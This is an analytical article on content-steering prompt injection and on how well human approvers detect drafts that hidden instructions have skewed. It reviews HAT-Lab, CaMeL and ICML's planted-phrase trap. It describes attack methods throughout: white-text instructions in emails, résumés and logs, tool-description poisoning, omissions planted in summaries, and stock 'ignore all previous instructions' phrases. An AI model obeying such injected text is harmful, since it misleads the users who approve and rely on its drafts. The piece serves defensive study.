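# Can a human reviewer detect an AI draft shaped by an attacker's injected instructions?

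## How injected instructions can change a draft, and what it means to detect it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can use tools. It searches an inbox, opens web pages and files, drafts replies and sometimes sends them. This requires reading text that other people wrote, and anyone who can get text in front of the agent can put instructions in it. In an indirect prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads for a task, as if its user had given them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the way these applications give the model the developer's instructions and a stranger's text in one stream of natural language, with nothing that reliably marks where one ends and the other begins.

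Most research on injected instructions is about hijacked actions, where the agent forwards a password, pays a stranger or deletes a file. In content steering, the injection changes what the agent writes, while the recipient, tool and action stay as the user intended. In many workplaces, a person (the approver) reads the agent's draft and decides whether to send, submit or use it. If the injection has changed only the wording, the approver may be the last check on it.

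### From a supplier's email to an approved draft

Suppose a purchasing officer asks an agent to read the quotes from several suppliers and draft a recommendation to the head of finance. One supplier's email has a paragraph in white text under the signature that tells any AI assistant comparing offers to recommend this supplier and to treat "reliability" as the deciding criterion. The officer sees only an ordinary quote when opening the email, but the agent also receives the hidden paragraph. If the agent follows it, it writes a competent memo that favors the wrong supplier. The officer reads the memo, finds it sensible and sends it.

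This memo is manipulated relative to the clean draft, which the agent would have written for the same task without the injected instructions. Nobody in the story ever sees the clean draft. In a close parallel from security theory, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) judges an agent against a reference agent that runs the same plan with a model that never obeys untrusted content. That work is about leaks of private data, not skewed memos, but the same logic applies.

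The supplier story is invented, but it resembles real cases. Microsoft (2026) gives a similar hypothetical, in which a chief financial officer's assistant recommends a cloud vendor. Its researchers then report finding, in 60 days of email traffic, 50 distinct prompts from 31 real companies meant to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source. Most were planted through "Summarize with AI" links that write to an assistant's memory, which is a different route from a poisoned quote but has the same motive. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI's security chief also said that one thing attackers want is to bias an agent's opinion while it shops.

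Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, and roughly 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations. Most were crude, of the "ignore all previous instructions" type, and they mostly failed. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. Experiments with altered facts show that an instruction that fits the task succeeds more often, so the 8% is not a good estimate of a careful attacker's success rate.

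### Altered facts, slant and payloads

The simplest change is to a fact or a ranking. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of an agent that summarizes a $500 invoice as requested but reports the amount as $50, because the invoice contained an instruction to do so. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, use a workshop announcement in which 10 a.m. becomes 11 a.m. and everything else stays correct. They built attacks of this kind for tasks from existing benchmarks and compared them with attacks that demanded one fixed, unrelated output. They excluded errors that also appeared without the injection, and counted a task as broken if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All seven models they tested were more vulnerable to the attacks that stayed close to the task. On language tasks, the success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage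 points higher for these attacks, depending on the model. Even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist injection, it rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. The attacks that fool the model more often therefore also give the approver less to notice.

Slant is harder to pinpoint, because every sentence in a slanted draft can be true. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a provider could only attach instructions to its own product's listing. It could not change any fact about the candidate products and knew nothing about the user. Its instructions told the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the agent knew of the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The agent, running on GPT-5, then wrote the persuasive advice itself. Compared with neutral listing text, the instructions raised the share of episodes in which the user chose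 the product by 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 in the other two. In a third of the episodes, the product was the weaker option on public quality and cost. Language models simulated all the users, so the results show that an agent can write such advice but are much weaker evidence of how people would respond to it.

Injected instructions can also slant a draft through omission. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), text planted in computer logs led a model to write summaries that left out an attack, softened it or concluded that no action was needed. With only naive defenses, the most effective technique did this in 96% of cases, and in none of them did the model explicitly mislabel the attack as "benign". A reader looking for a false statement in those summaries could easily find none.

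A payload is something in a draft that does harm when it is opened, run, paid or read by another machine, such as a link, a code package, an account number or hidden text. The supplier's planted paragraph could also have asked for a payload, such as a link to an "updated price list" at the foot of the memo. In a case Chang and colleagues describe, a spreadsheet cell made a model print a control sequence containing data from other rows. The model only produced text, but the Terminal program on a Mac interpreted the sequence and sent the data out in a network request. Checking the harmful item itself helps against a payload, but reading the draft's argument closely does not.

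### Why the usual defenses leave the text to a person

Early defenses tried to recognize malicious text as it came in, an approach OpenAI has largely stopped relying on. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the more developed attacks resemble social engineering, and recognizing one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore tries to limit what a deceived agent can do. In its framework, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. A mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks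 the transmission and has the agent try another way.

Under the link check described in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the agent may load a page automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address in public. The reason is that an address that exists apart from the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the crawler has not seen the address, the agent looks for another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI acknowledges that this does not guarantee the page's content is trustworthy or free of misleading instructions.

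These safeguards would not flag the supplier memo. The poisoned email is a source, but there is no sink of the kind they monitor, because the memo goes to a colleague whom the user named and contains no private data bound for an outsider.

CaMeL, the best-known design for stopping injection by construction, has the same gap. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model, with no access to tools, processes the untrusted text. The system tracks where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before any tool call. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues cite CaMeL's result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL solved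 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. That result does not cover harms confined to text, which Narisetty and colleagues report the CaMeL paper names as an explicit non-goal. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the system checks the inputs to tools but does not inspect the agent's final output.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The agent writes a three-line program that reads the calendar, has a model format the result, and emails it to John Doe's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a fourth line or change the address, but it can still rewrite the body of the email in any way.

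The memo has to depend on what the suppliers wrote, because the agent's job is to compare their quotes. A rule that stopped untrusted text from influencing the draft would also prevent that comparison, so this weakness isn't an oversight that better engineering would fix. A recipient can be checked against the user's request ("my boss"), but a recommended supplier can't, because the user is relying on the agent to work out which one to choose.

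*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a defense that compares each part of a proposed tool call with what the user authorized. On a synthetic benchmark, it stopped all 134 attacks on recipients, file paths and other fields that decide whom or what a call reaches. But it missed 24 of the 32 attacks on content fields, including every attack on an email's subject line, an event's description or a file's contents. The paper lists harmful text sent to an authorized recipient as out of scope.

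One result seems to point the other way. Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo tasks on which a recent model resisted every original attack, and rewrote the attacks to stay on topic and change only content. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defense and 2.5%, or one case in 40, with CaMeL. But CaMeL also completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks, and finishing fewer memos would by itself reduce the number of manipulated ones. "Content" in this experiment also includes amounts and recipients passed to tools, which CaMeL does check, so the category is broader than content steering. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads them, may be more encouraging, with 7.5% attack success and 90% of tasks completed. However, that is a difference between three successful attacks and seven with no defense, which is too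 few to support a firm conclusion.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, and found that all of them rely on the user for security in some form. Sixteen let the user limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works, and 14 let the user write policies. None used a language model to check each action against the user's original request, though academic papers often propose this. The analysis relies on public documentation, so it may miss mechanisms the companies have not disclosed.

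The phrase "relies on the user" should not be too reassuring. Six of the 21 systems have no approval step while the agent runs. In the others, the user typically presses a button to approve a shell command or a file write, which doesn't show that they have read the prose closely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

### What would count as detecting it

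The purchasing officer notices a problem if the memo seems to favor one supplier a little too strongly. The officer identifies the problem by correctly saying that the memo overstates this supplier's case because someone tampered with the agent's instructions. The officer acts by withholding approval because of the problem.

A reviewer can do any one of these without the others. The officer may notice the odd tone, soften it and send the memo with its conclusion intact. Or the officer may reject the memo out of a vague dislike, which protects the company this time but leaves the poisoned email in the inbox for the next draft. Asking participants afterwards whether anything seemed strange measures noticing. Recording whether they pressed "send" comes closer to measuring acting, provided the experiment also establishes why they held back. The difference matters in, for example, a study of 303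 users and compromised agents.

Studies also mix up whether a reader can tell that a machine wrote a draft, that the draft is false, or that an attacker steered it. The approver of an agent's draft already knows a machine wrote it, so the large literature on whether people can recognize AI writing is of little use here. Falsehood is more relevant, but it is not the same as steering. Agents sometimes misread price tables without any attacker involved, so a false draft may not have been steered. The slanted memo was steered even though each sentence in it checks out.

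A supplier can also mislead the agent without injecting an instruction. If it openly claims a two-week delivery time when the true figure is six weeks, the agent may well accept the claim and recommend the supplier. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation, where data the agent must read to make a decision sways that decision without posing as a command. An approver who checks facts might catch the false delivery time and miss a hidden instruction, or the reverse. Someone who only wants to avoid a bad purchase will care about both, but an experiment that measures detection has to settle in advance which of the two it plants.

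### Hits, false alarms and rare attacks

A reader who flags every draft catches every manipulated one, so the share caught is not enough to judge a reader. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, starts from two numbers. The hit rate is the share of manipulated drafts that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean drafts flagged.

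The standard model supposes that each draft produces some level of suspicion in the reader. Across clean drafts these levels form a bell curve, and across manipulated drafts they form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. It captures how well the reader separates manipulated from clean drafts, independent of how readily the reader raises an alarm. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion the reader needs before raising one, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

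d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag a draft.

A reader with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d' of about 1.5 (0.25 + 1.28) and a c of about 0.5. How useful that reader is depends on the base rate, the share of all drafts that are manipulated. If 5 in 1,000 drafts are manipulated (an invented figure, and possibly a high one for an ordinary office), the reader catches 3 of the 5 and raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly 97% of the alarms are wrong. The table keeps d' fixed and changes only the criterion.

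| Reader with d' of about 1.5 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | Caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 95% | 54% | −0.9 | almost 5 | about 540 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 3 | about 100 |
| Trusting | 21% | 1% | 1.6 | about 1 | about 10 |

Nobody would keep using an agent while rejecting more than half of its good drafts. Work pressure pushes the approver towards the bottom row, where they let through four of the five manipulated drafts and about nine in ten alarms are still false.

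Measuring d' and the criterion separately also helps prevent a common misreading of experiments. People who are warned about manipulation will probably flag more manipulated drafts. If they also flag correspondingly more clean ones, d' has not changed, and the warning has not made them better at telling the two apart. The warning may still be worthwhile if a missed attack would do enough harm. But a study without clean drafts cannot distinguish better judgment from a greater readiness to flag any draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the same output from another source would get, could raise the criterion, or lower d' if people read less carefully.

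### A ceiling for any reader who has only the text

Training and patience might raise d', but only up to a limit set by how much the injection changes the probabilities of the drafts the agent could produce for a task. The total variation distance measures this change as the largest difference the injection makes to the probability of any one set of texts. It runs from 0, when steered and clean drafts are statistically identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

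A reader who has only the draft is, in effect, choosing a set of texts to flag. The hit rate is the probability that a steered draft falls in this set, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that a clean one does. Their difference is therefore one of the differences over which total variation takes the maximum:

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

Flipping a coin in doubtful cases doesn't help, since that only averages over several such sets.

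Suppose the clean agent recommends supplier A 20% of the time, because the quotes are close and the agent is somewhat random, and the steered agent recommends A 60% of the time. Suppose also that memos recommending any given supplier read the same whichever agent wrote them. The total variation distance is then 0.4. The best the reader can do is flag every memo that recommends A, which gives a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. No reader could achieve the moderate reader's gap of 0.5 between the two rates, shown in the table, on this task.

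Detection is harder when attacks are rare. If 5 of 1,000 memos are steered, about 199 clean memos and 3 steered ones recommend A. Seeing A recommended raises the probability of steering from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and nothing else in the memo can raise it further. A reader who wants to flag no more than 1% of clean memos can flag only a few of the A memos, chosen at random, and will catch 3% of all steered memos.

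This ceiling depends on the assumption that the memos read alike. A clumsy injection that fills the memo with superlatives pushes the distance up towards 1 and gives a careful reader something to find. An attacker who knows about the approver has good reason to avoid that, even if it means winning less often. An injection that moved A from 20% to only 30% would cap the gap at 0.1. The ceiling also applies only to a reader who has just a single draft. It is higher for someone who can open the suppliers' original quotes or compare many drafts from the same agent.

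## An experiment with compromised agents and 303 users

In February 2026, Li and colleagues reported a study that came closer than any earlier one to testing the approver directly. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform where 303 participants did everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that were already compromised. When participants had seen only a general warning at the start, they noticed something odd in 8.6% of tasks and could say what had gone wrong in 2.7%. The study has no clean drafts for comparison, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. Still, these flaws don't easily explain its basic result, which is that most people who received manipulated output reported nothing wrong with it.

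### Nine tasks, each with an attack

Five of the nine tasks fit content steering well. In one, the participant asks an agent to write cover letters, and white text in a job advertisement tells the agent to spell "University" as "Universität", so an English letter contains a German word. In another, an agent ranks job candidates, and an invisible layer in one candidate's PDF résumé inflates that person's qualifications. A medical agent scores a patient's answers to the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and hidden text in the file makes it report a dangerously high score for someone who is not severely depressed. A fourth agent assesses a job applicant's code, and a comment in it skews the assessment.

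In the travel task, an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare is planted in the description of a ride-booking tool, which the agent reads to learn how the tool works. The participant gets a tidy price comparison with one wrong price.

In two other tasks, the agent leaks data. A mail agent reads an email that tells it to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. A secretary agent books a medical appointment and then a flight, and copies "recent heart surgery" into the airline's special requirements field. This second leak happens because the agent fails to keep the two bookings separate, without any planted instruction.

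The remaining two tasks fall in between. A search agent reads a web page that makes it turn off its search tool and invent the citations in its answer. A coding agent reads a poisoned developer guide and recommends a malicious package, which is a payload.

The cover letter, hiring and medical tasks most resemble the purchasing officer's situation. In each, the participant asked for a piece of work, hidden text in the source material changed the result, and anyone who opened the source would have seen an ordinary document. In the mail task, the agent's actions did the damage, so a low detection rate there is little evidence of how well people detect altered drafts.

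### Warnings and questions

Doing all nine tasks would have taken more than two hours, so each participant did three, in one of three fixed blocks:

- cover letter, hiring and travel
- medical report, code package and code assessment
- secretary, mail and web search

Each task came with a role and a goal, such as a project manager choosing the best candidate. The tutorial encouraged participants to focus on the task and didn't mention that the agents were compromised. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the researchers' own trials, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant received manipulated output.

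Each participant also got one of three warnings. The mildest was a notice at the start of the experiment. The second was a small icon with a warning beside each of the agent's replies. The third was an alert that interrupted participants when the agent produced suspicious output and that they had to acknowledge before continuing. No group went without a warning, though only 24% of the people who got the opening notice confirmed having seen it.

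The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Anyone who gave either answer then had to describe what seemed wrong. The researchers counted an attack as correctly identified if the description matched how the attack worked.

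Several features of this procedure could have distorted the rates, and not all in the same direction. Counting "unsure" answers raises them. Asking directly does too, since a person who felt no suspicion while reading may feel some when asked. In the cover letter questionnaire, right after the question about anything unusual, participants read that one letter had contained manipulated content and were asked how severe they thought that was. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, people answering about their second and third tasks already knew that the first had been attacked.

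However, participants who answered "yes" had to write an explanation, while those who answered "no" only had to type "N/A". Paid survey respondents are known to avoid answers that bring extra questions, so some who had noticed something may have answered "no" because it was quicker.

None of this measured acting. The headline rates don't record whether participants refused to use the cover letter or rejected the candidate ranking.

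### What the percentages count

Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the opening notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. They correctly identified the attack in 2.7% of cases with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

The study presents these as shares of participants, but the figures only work as shares of tasks. Its results list 183 people in the notice group, and no whole number out of 183 comes to 8.6%. With three tasks each, those people gave 549 answers, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other rates also fit, as 36 and 45 out of 180. Elsewhere the study counts 85 participants who noticed an attack, or 28% of all 303, so more than a quarter apparently caught at least one of their three attacks. The rate per task is more useful to an approver because each draft needs its own decision.

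The inconsistent group sizes are a bigger problem. The method section describes random assignment into balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Only the second set of sizes reproduces the published percentages, including the overall rate of 14.1%. Balanced random assignment is unlikely to make one group three times as large as each of the others. If, for example, the researchers ran the notice group first and added the others later, the groups could differ in more than the warning they saw.

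If the groups are comparable, the gap between 8.6% and 25.0% is far too large to be chance. But the gap between the reminder and the alert is only 36 answers against 45, and two equally effective warnings would differ by that much fairly often. The study ranks the alert above the reminder, but its data on noticing don't establish that order.

Every participant saw only attacked tasks, which is a more basic limitation. The researchers ran the agents without attacks only to check that different models produced similar output, and they didn't show that output to participants, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If participants had answered "yes" or "unsure" for 5% of clean drafts in the notice group and 17% in the alert group, sensitivity (d') would be about 0.3 in both groups, and the alert would only have made people more suspicious.

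The identification figures are some evidence against that reading, because suspicion alone shouldn't make people better at describing the attack. Correct descriptions rose from about 15 in 549 to 31 in 180. However, the alert appeared at the suspicious output, so it may have given people part of the answer.

The alert achieved little. A dialog stopped people at the manipulated output and made them acknowledge a warning, but in three-quarters of tasks they still said they had noticed nothing unusual. In a real product, software would also have to detect which outputs are suspicious enough to interrupt for. If it could reliably recognize a manipulated draft, it could withhold the draft, and the approver would hardly be needed.

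### Easy and hard things to check

The alert's effect varied a great deal from task to task.

| Task | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with the alert | What a check would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% | Looking up a citation |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% | Rereading the letter |
| Travel prices | 7.9% | 15% | Getting the fare from another source |
| Mail | 9.3% | 15% | Comparing the agent's emails with the request |

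Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort verification takes. An interruption makes people look again, which helps if a second look is enough. If the check takes more work than that, interrupted people still can't settle the matter, so they guess.

This is plausible, but the samples are small. If the 60 people in the alert group were spread evenly over the blocks, about 20 did each task. The 40% for cover letters would then be 8 people and the 15% for travel would be 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.16). The tasks also differ in more than the effort of checking. "Universität" stands out in an English letter, while a fare that is $10 too high looks like any other fare. The alert may simply have helped people catch attacks that leave visible errors in the text.

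The supplier memo from the earlier example would resemble the travel task. It has no strange spelling, and checking it means comparing the quotes again. It is a little worrying that only 6.3% of people with the opening notice reported anything odd about the cover letters, even though rereading them would have been enough.

A much larger experiment supports the general idea that effort matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark them. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

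The extra effort in that experiment came after the error had been found, whereas Li and colleagues describe the effort of finding it. An approver faces both. The purchasing officer has to reread the quotes to discover that the memo is slanted, then write a new memo or get one written. Reporting a problem in HAT-Lab took a sentence or two of explanation, so people in a busy office might well report fewer problems than these participants did.

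An alert that works three times in 40 minutes may also stop working when it appears all day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was answering hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 reports, users couldn't tell from the prompt what they were approving. For instance, it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. Every task in HAT-Lab involved a real attack, but in an office where manipulated drafts are rare, most alerts would be false, and people would learn that from experience.

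### Task focus and partial checking

Participants' comments give some idea of why they missed so much. One IT professional had not noticed any risk alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems". Li and colleagues call this task-focused tunneling. A student reported partial checking: "I only checked the first few things if they matched", and trusted the agent after that. The researchers identify four further patterns:

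- letting an agent's usefulness outweigh a known risk
- taking a warning as a sign that the system is safe
- assuming that a capable agent must also be a secure one
- becoming less careful after good experiences

These categories come from what people wrote about themselves. They are reasonable hypotheses, but the study doesn't show how many misses each one caused, and people are often poor judges of why they missed something.

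Recordings of behavior are better evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, logged what 36 people did as they checked a coding agent's work. Each participant completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. No attacker was involved. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result, or 39%.

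In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done some checking beyond the compulsory automatic test. In 23 cases, this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in 5 of those they looked at it and didn't understand what it meant.

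Dissanayake and colleagues' 39% is much higher than HAT-Lab's 8.6%, for fairly clear reasons. Dissanayake's participants had a written list of requirements and knew that code could pass the automatic checks and still be wrong. They also saw their results halfway through, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Someone approving a memo often has nothing definite to check it against and no good reason to check, and a slanted recommendation may not violate any requirement the approver could have written down.

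Experienced professionals also take shortcuts, usually for good reasons. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers couldn't read everything their agents produced. Many assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the output for anything that looked out of place.

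Content steering would get past most of these habits. The purchasing officer's agent plans to read the quotes, compare them and draft a recommendation, and it carries out that plan with or without an injection. There is no test suite to run on a memo. Skimming can catch a "Universität" but not a criterion that has been given too much weight. One developer ran the same prompt on two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That guards against one agent's random mistakes, but if both agents read the same poisoned email, they may well agree because of it.

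Another developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Reading every line is more than most approvers do, but it is a weak check if the reader doesn't know what a wrong line would look like.

In these cases people do read, but they rely on cues that a steered draft can easily provide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The search agent in HAT-Lab produced such an answer, with invented references.

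This overall tendency is usually called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. HAT-Lab's participants had no serious accountability. They earned about €9 an hour, and no real hiring depended on their decisions. A manager who has to defend a decision may read more carefully, but may also read less carefully when it is the thirtieth draft that week from an agent that has always been reliable. It therefore isn't clear whether the laboratory rate is too high or too low for real workplaces.

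### Stopping without noticing

HAT-Lab's questions covered only whether people noticed a problem, so they could have missed people who would have protected themselves without understanding why. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens. In its experiment, participants used web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share their data. Some worked alone, and others supervised an agent that did the clicking. The supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than those working alone for 10 of the 16 designs and less often for two. Both groups avoided it every time for the other four.

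Yet supervisors were slightly less aware of the manipulation. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% for people working alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Supervisors did better because they were cautious, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

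That kind of caution would help an approver only if they saw something unexpected. The supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study could watch the agent skip a step, but with content steering, the agent takes every step it should and hands over a finished text. The narrowing of attention applies more readily to approvers. An officer who starts from a memo recommending supplier A is likely to examine A's offer and never look properly at B's.

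### Confidence and expertise

Before the tasks, 96.4% of HAT-Lab's participants expressed at least moderate confidence that they could spot problems in AI output, and 75.9% said they often checked it. Neither answer predicted how often they noticed something. People with high confidence noticed something in 8.0% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for people with lower confidence. The rate was 8.3% for those who said they checked often and 8.2% for those who said they didn't. All four figures are well below the overall rate of 14.1%, so this analysis probably covers mainly the people who got the opening notice.

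Confidence after the fact is no better a guide. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who had missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. An approver who feels they read a draft less carefully than usual is probably right.

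HAT-Lab is less clear on whether distrust helps. In one analysis, initial trust in AI made no difference. In another, people who noticed an attack had started out with lower trust than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). The p-value for that difference is 0.021 in the text and 0.007 in the table. For self-reported vigilance, it is 0.045 in the text and 0.054 in the table, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Trust during the task correlated much more strongly with noticing problems. People who had little trust in the output noticed something in 23% of cases, compared with 7% for the rest. But the researchers asked about this trust after people had seen the output, so noticing a problem may have lowered their trust.

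Beck and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring attitudes to AI in a separate survey a week before the task. Skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Rejecting correct figures would also have lowered their accuracy, so they weren't just rejecting more of everything. General skepticism therefore probably helps, at least when reviewers can look up the correct answer.

HAT-Lab's most surprising claim is that technical professionals notice less than other people, which Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox". Their rates were 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent worked properly.

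The gap between professionals and everyone else is not statistically significant. With the notice, the percentages correspond to 14 of 207 answers from professionals and 33 of 342 from everyone else, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.24. Pooling all three groups gives about 0.22. Both values overstate the evidence for a gap, because they treat three answers from one person as independent. The sharpest contrast is for the malicious code package, which 0.0% of professionals and 8.1% of others noticed, but those percentages fit 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37. The "professionals" are all from IT, so a programmer counted as an expert in the medical task and a nurse did not.

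The study has somewhat better evidence that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%, p = 0.003). But having a degree doesn't mean knowing the subject of the draft. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which used Python tasks, people who rated themselves more proficient in Python did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An approver who knows the subject well is probably better at spotting wrong facts, and HAT-Lab gives no good reason to think otherwise.

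### Trust after a missed attack

Participants who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more than before. One IT professional said the alert raised their awareness of threats, which "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as proof that someone was looking after security.

The ratings of the experience fit this. In the alert group, people who missed the attacks rated its pleasantness 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 among people who noticed one. Li and colleagues take the high ratings in this group as a sign that users value being interrupted, but the highest ratings came from the people the interruption had failed to help. The warnings may have had little to do with it, since an hour with a helpful agent might raise anyone's trust. A group with no attacks would have shown whether it does. If the warnings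 did raise trust, an approver who misses an attack despite a warning goes on to the next draft with more trust than before.

In the reminder and alert groups, by contrast, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training people on simulated attacks. But stated intentions are weak evidence of later behavior, and caution may fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be exaggerated, but an office agent will normally produce far more than one good draft between two bad ones.

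## Peer reviews submitted with phrases planted by hidden instructions

HAT-Lab asked paid participants what they had noticed in drafts that nobody was going to use. In early 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran something closer to a field test, although its purpose was to enforce a rule. ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent out for peer review. If a reviewer gave one of these papers to a language model and asked for a review, the draft would usually contain two phrases the organizers had chosen. The organizers then searched for those phrases in the submitted reviews.

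Much like the purchasing officer, these reviewers were deciding whether to submit a draft altered by hidden text in its source. They were experts in machine learning, so many presumably knew about prompt injection. The main difference from the purchasing officer's case is that the planted phrases were harmless and meant very little.

### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned them. The permissive one allowed reviewers to use them for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper or drafting the review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organizers' own account, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. Everyone the conference punished had agreed not to use a model.

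The organizers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a person reading the page, to include both phrases in the review. Software checked each submitted review for the two phrases assigned to its paper. A person read every match, in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only mentioning it.

Both phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers working under the ban. That is about 1% of all reviews, and 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", who review because they have submitted papers themselves. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

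### Why a match is unlikely to be a coincidence

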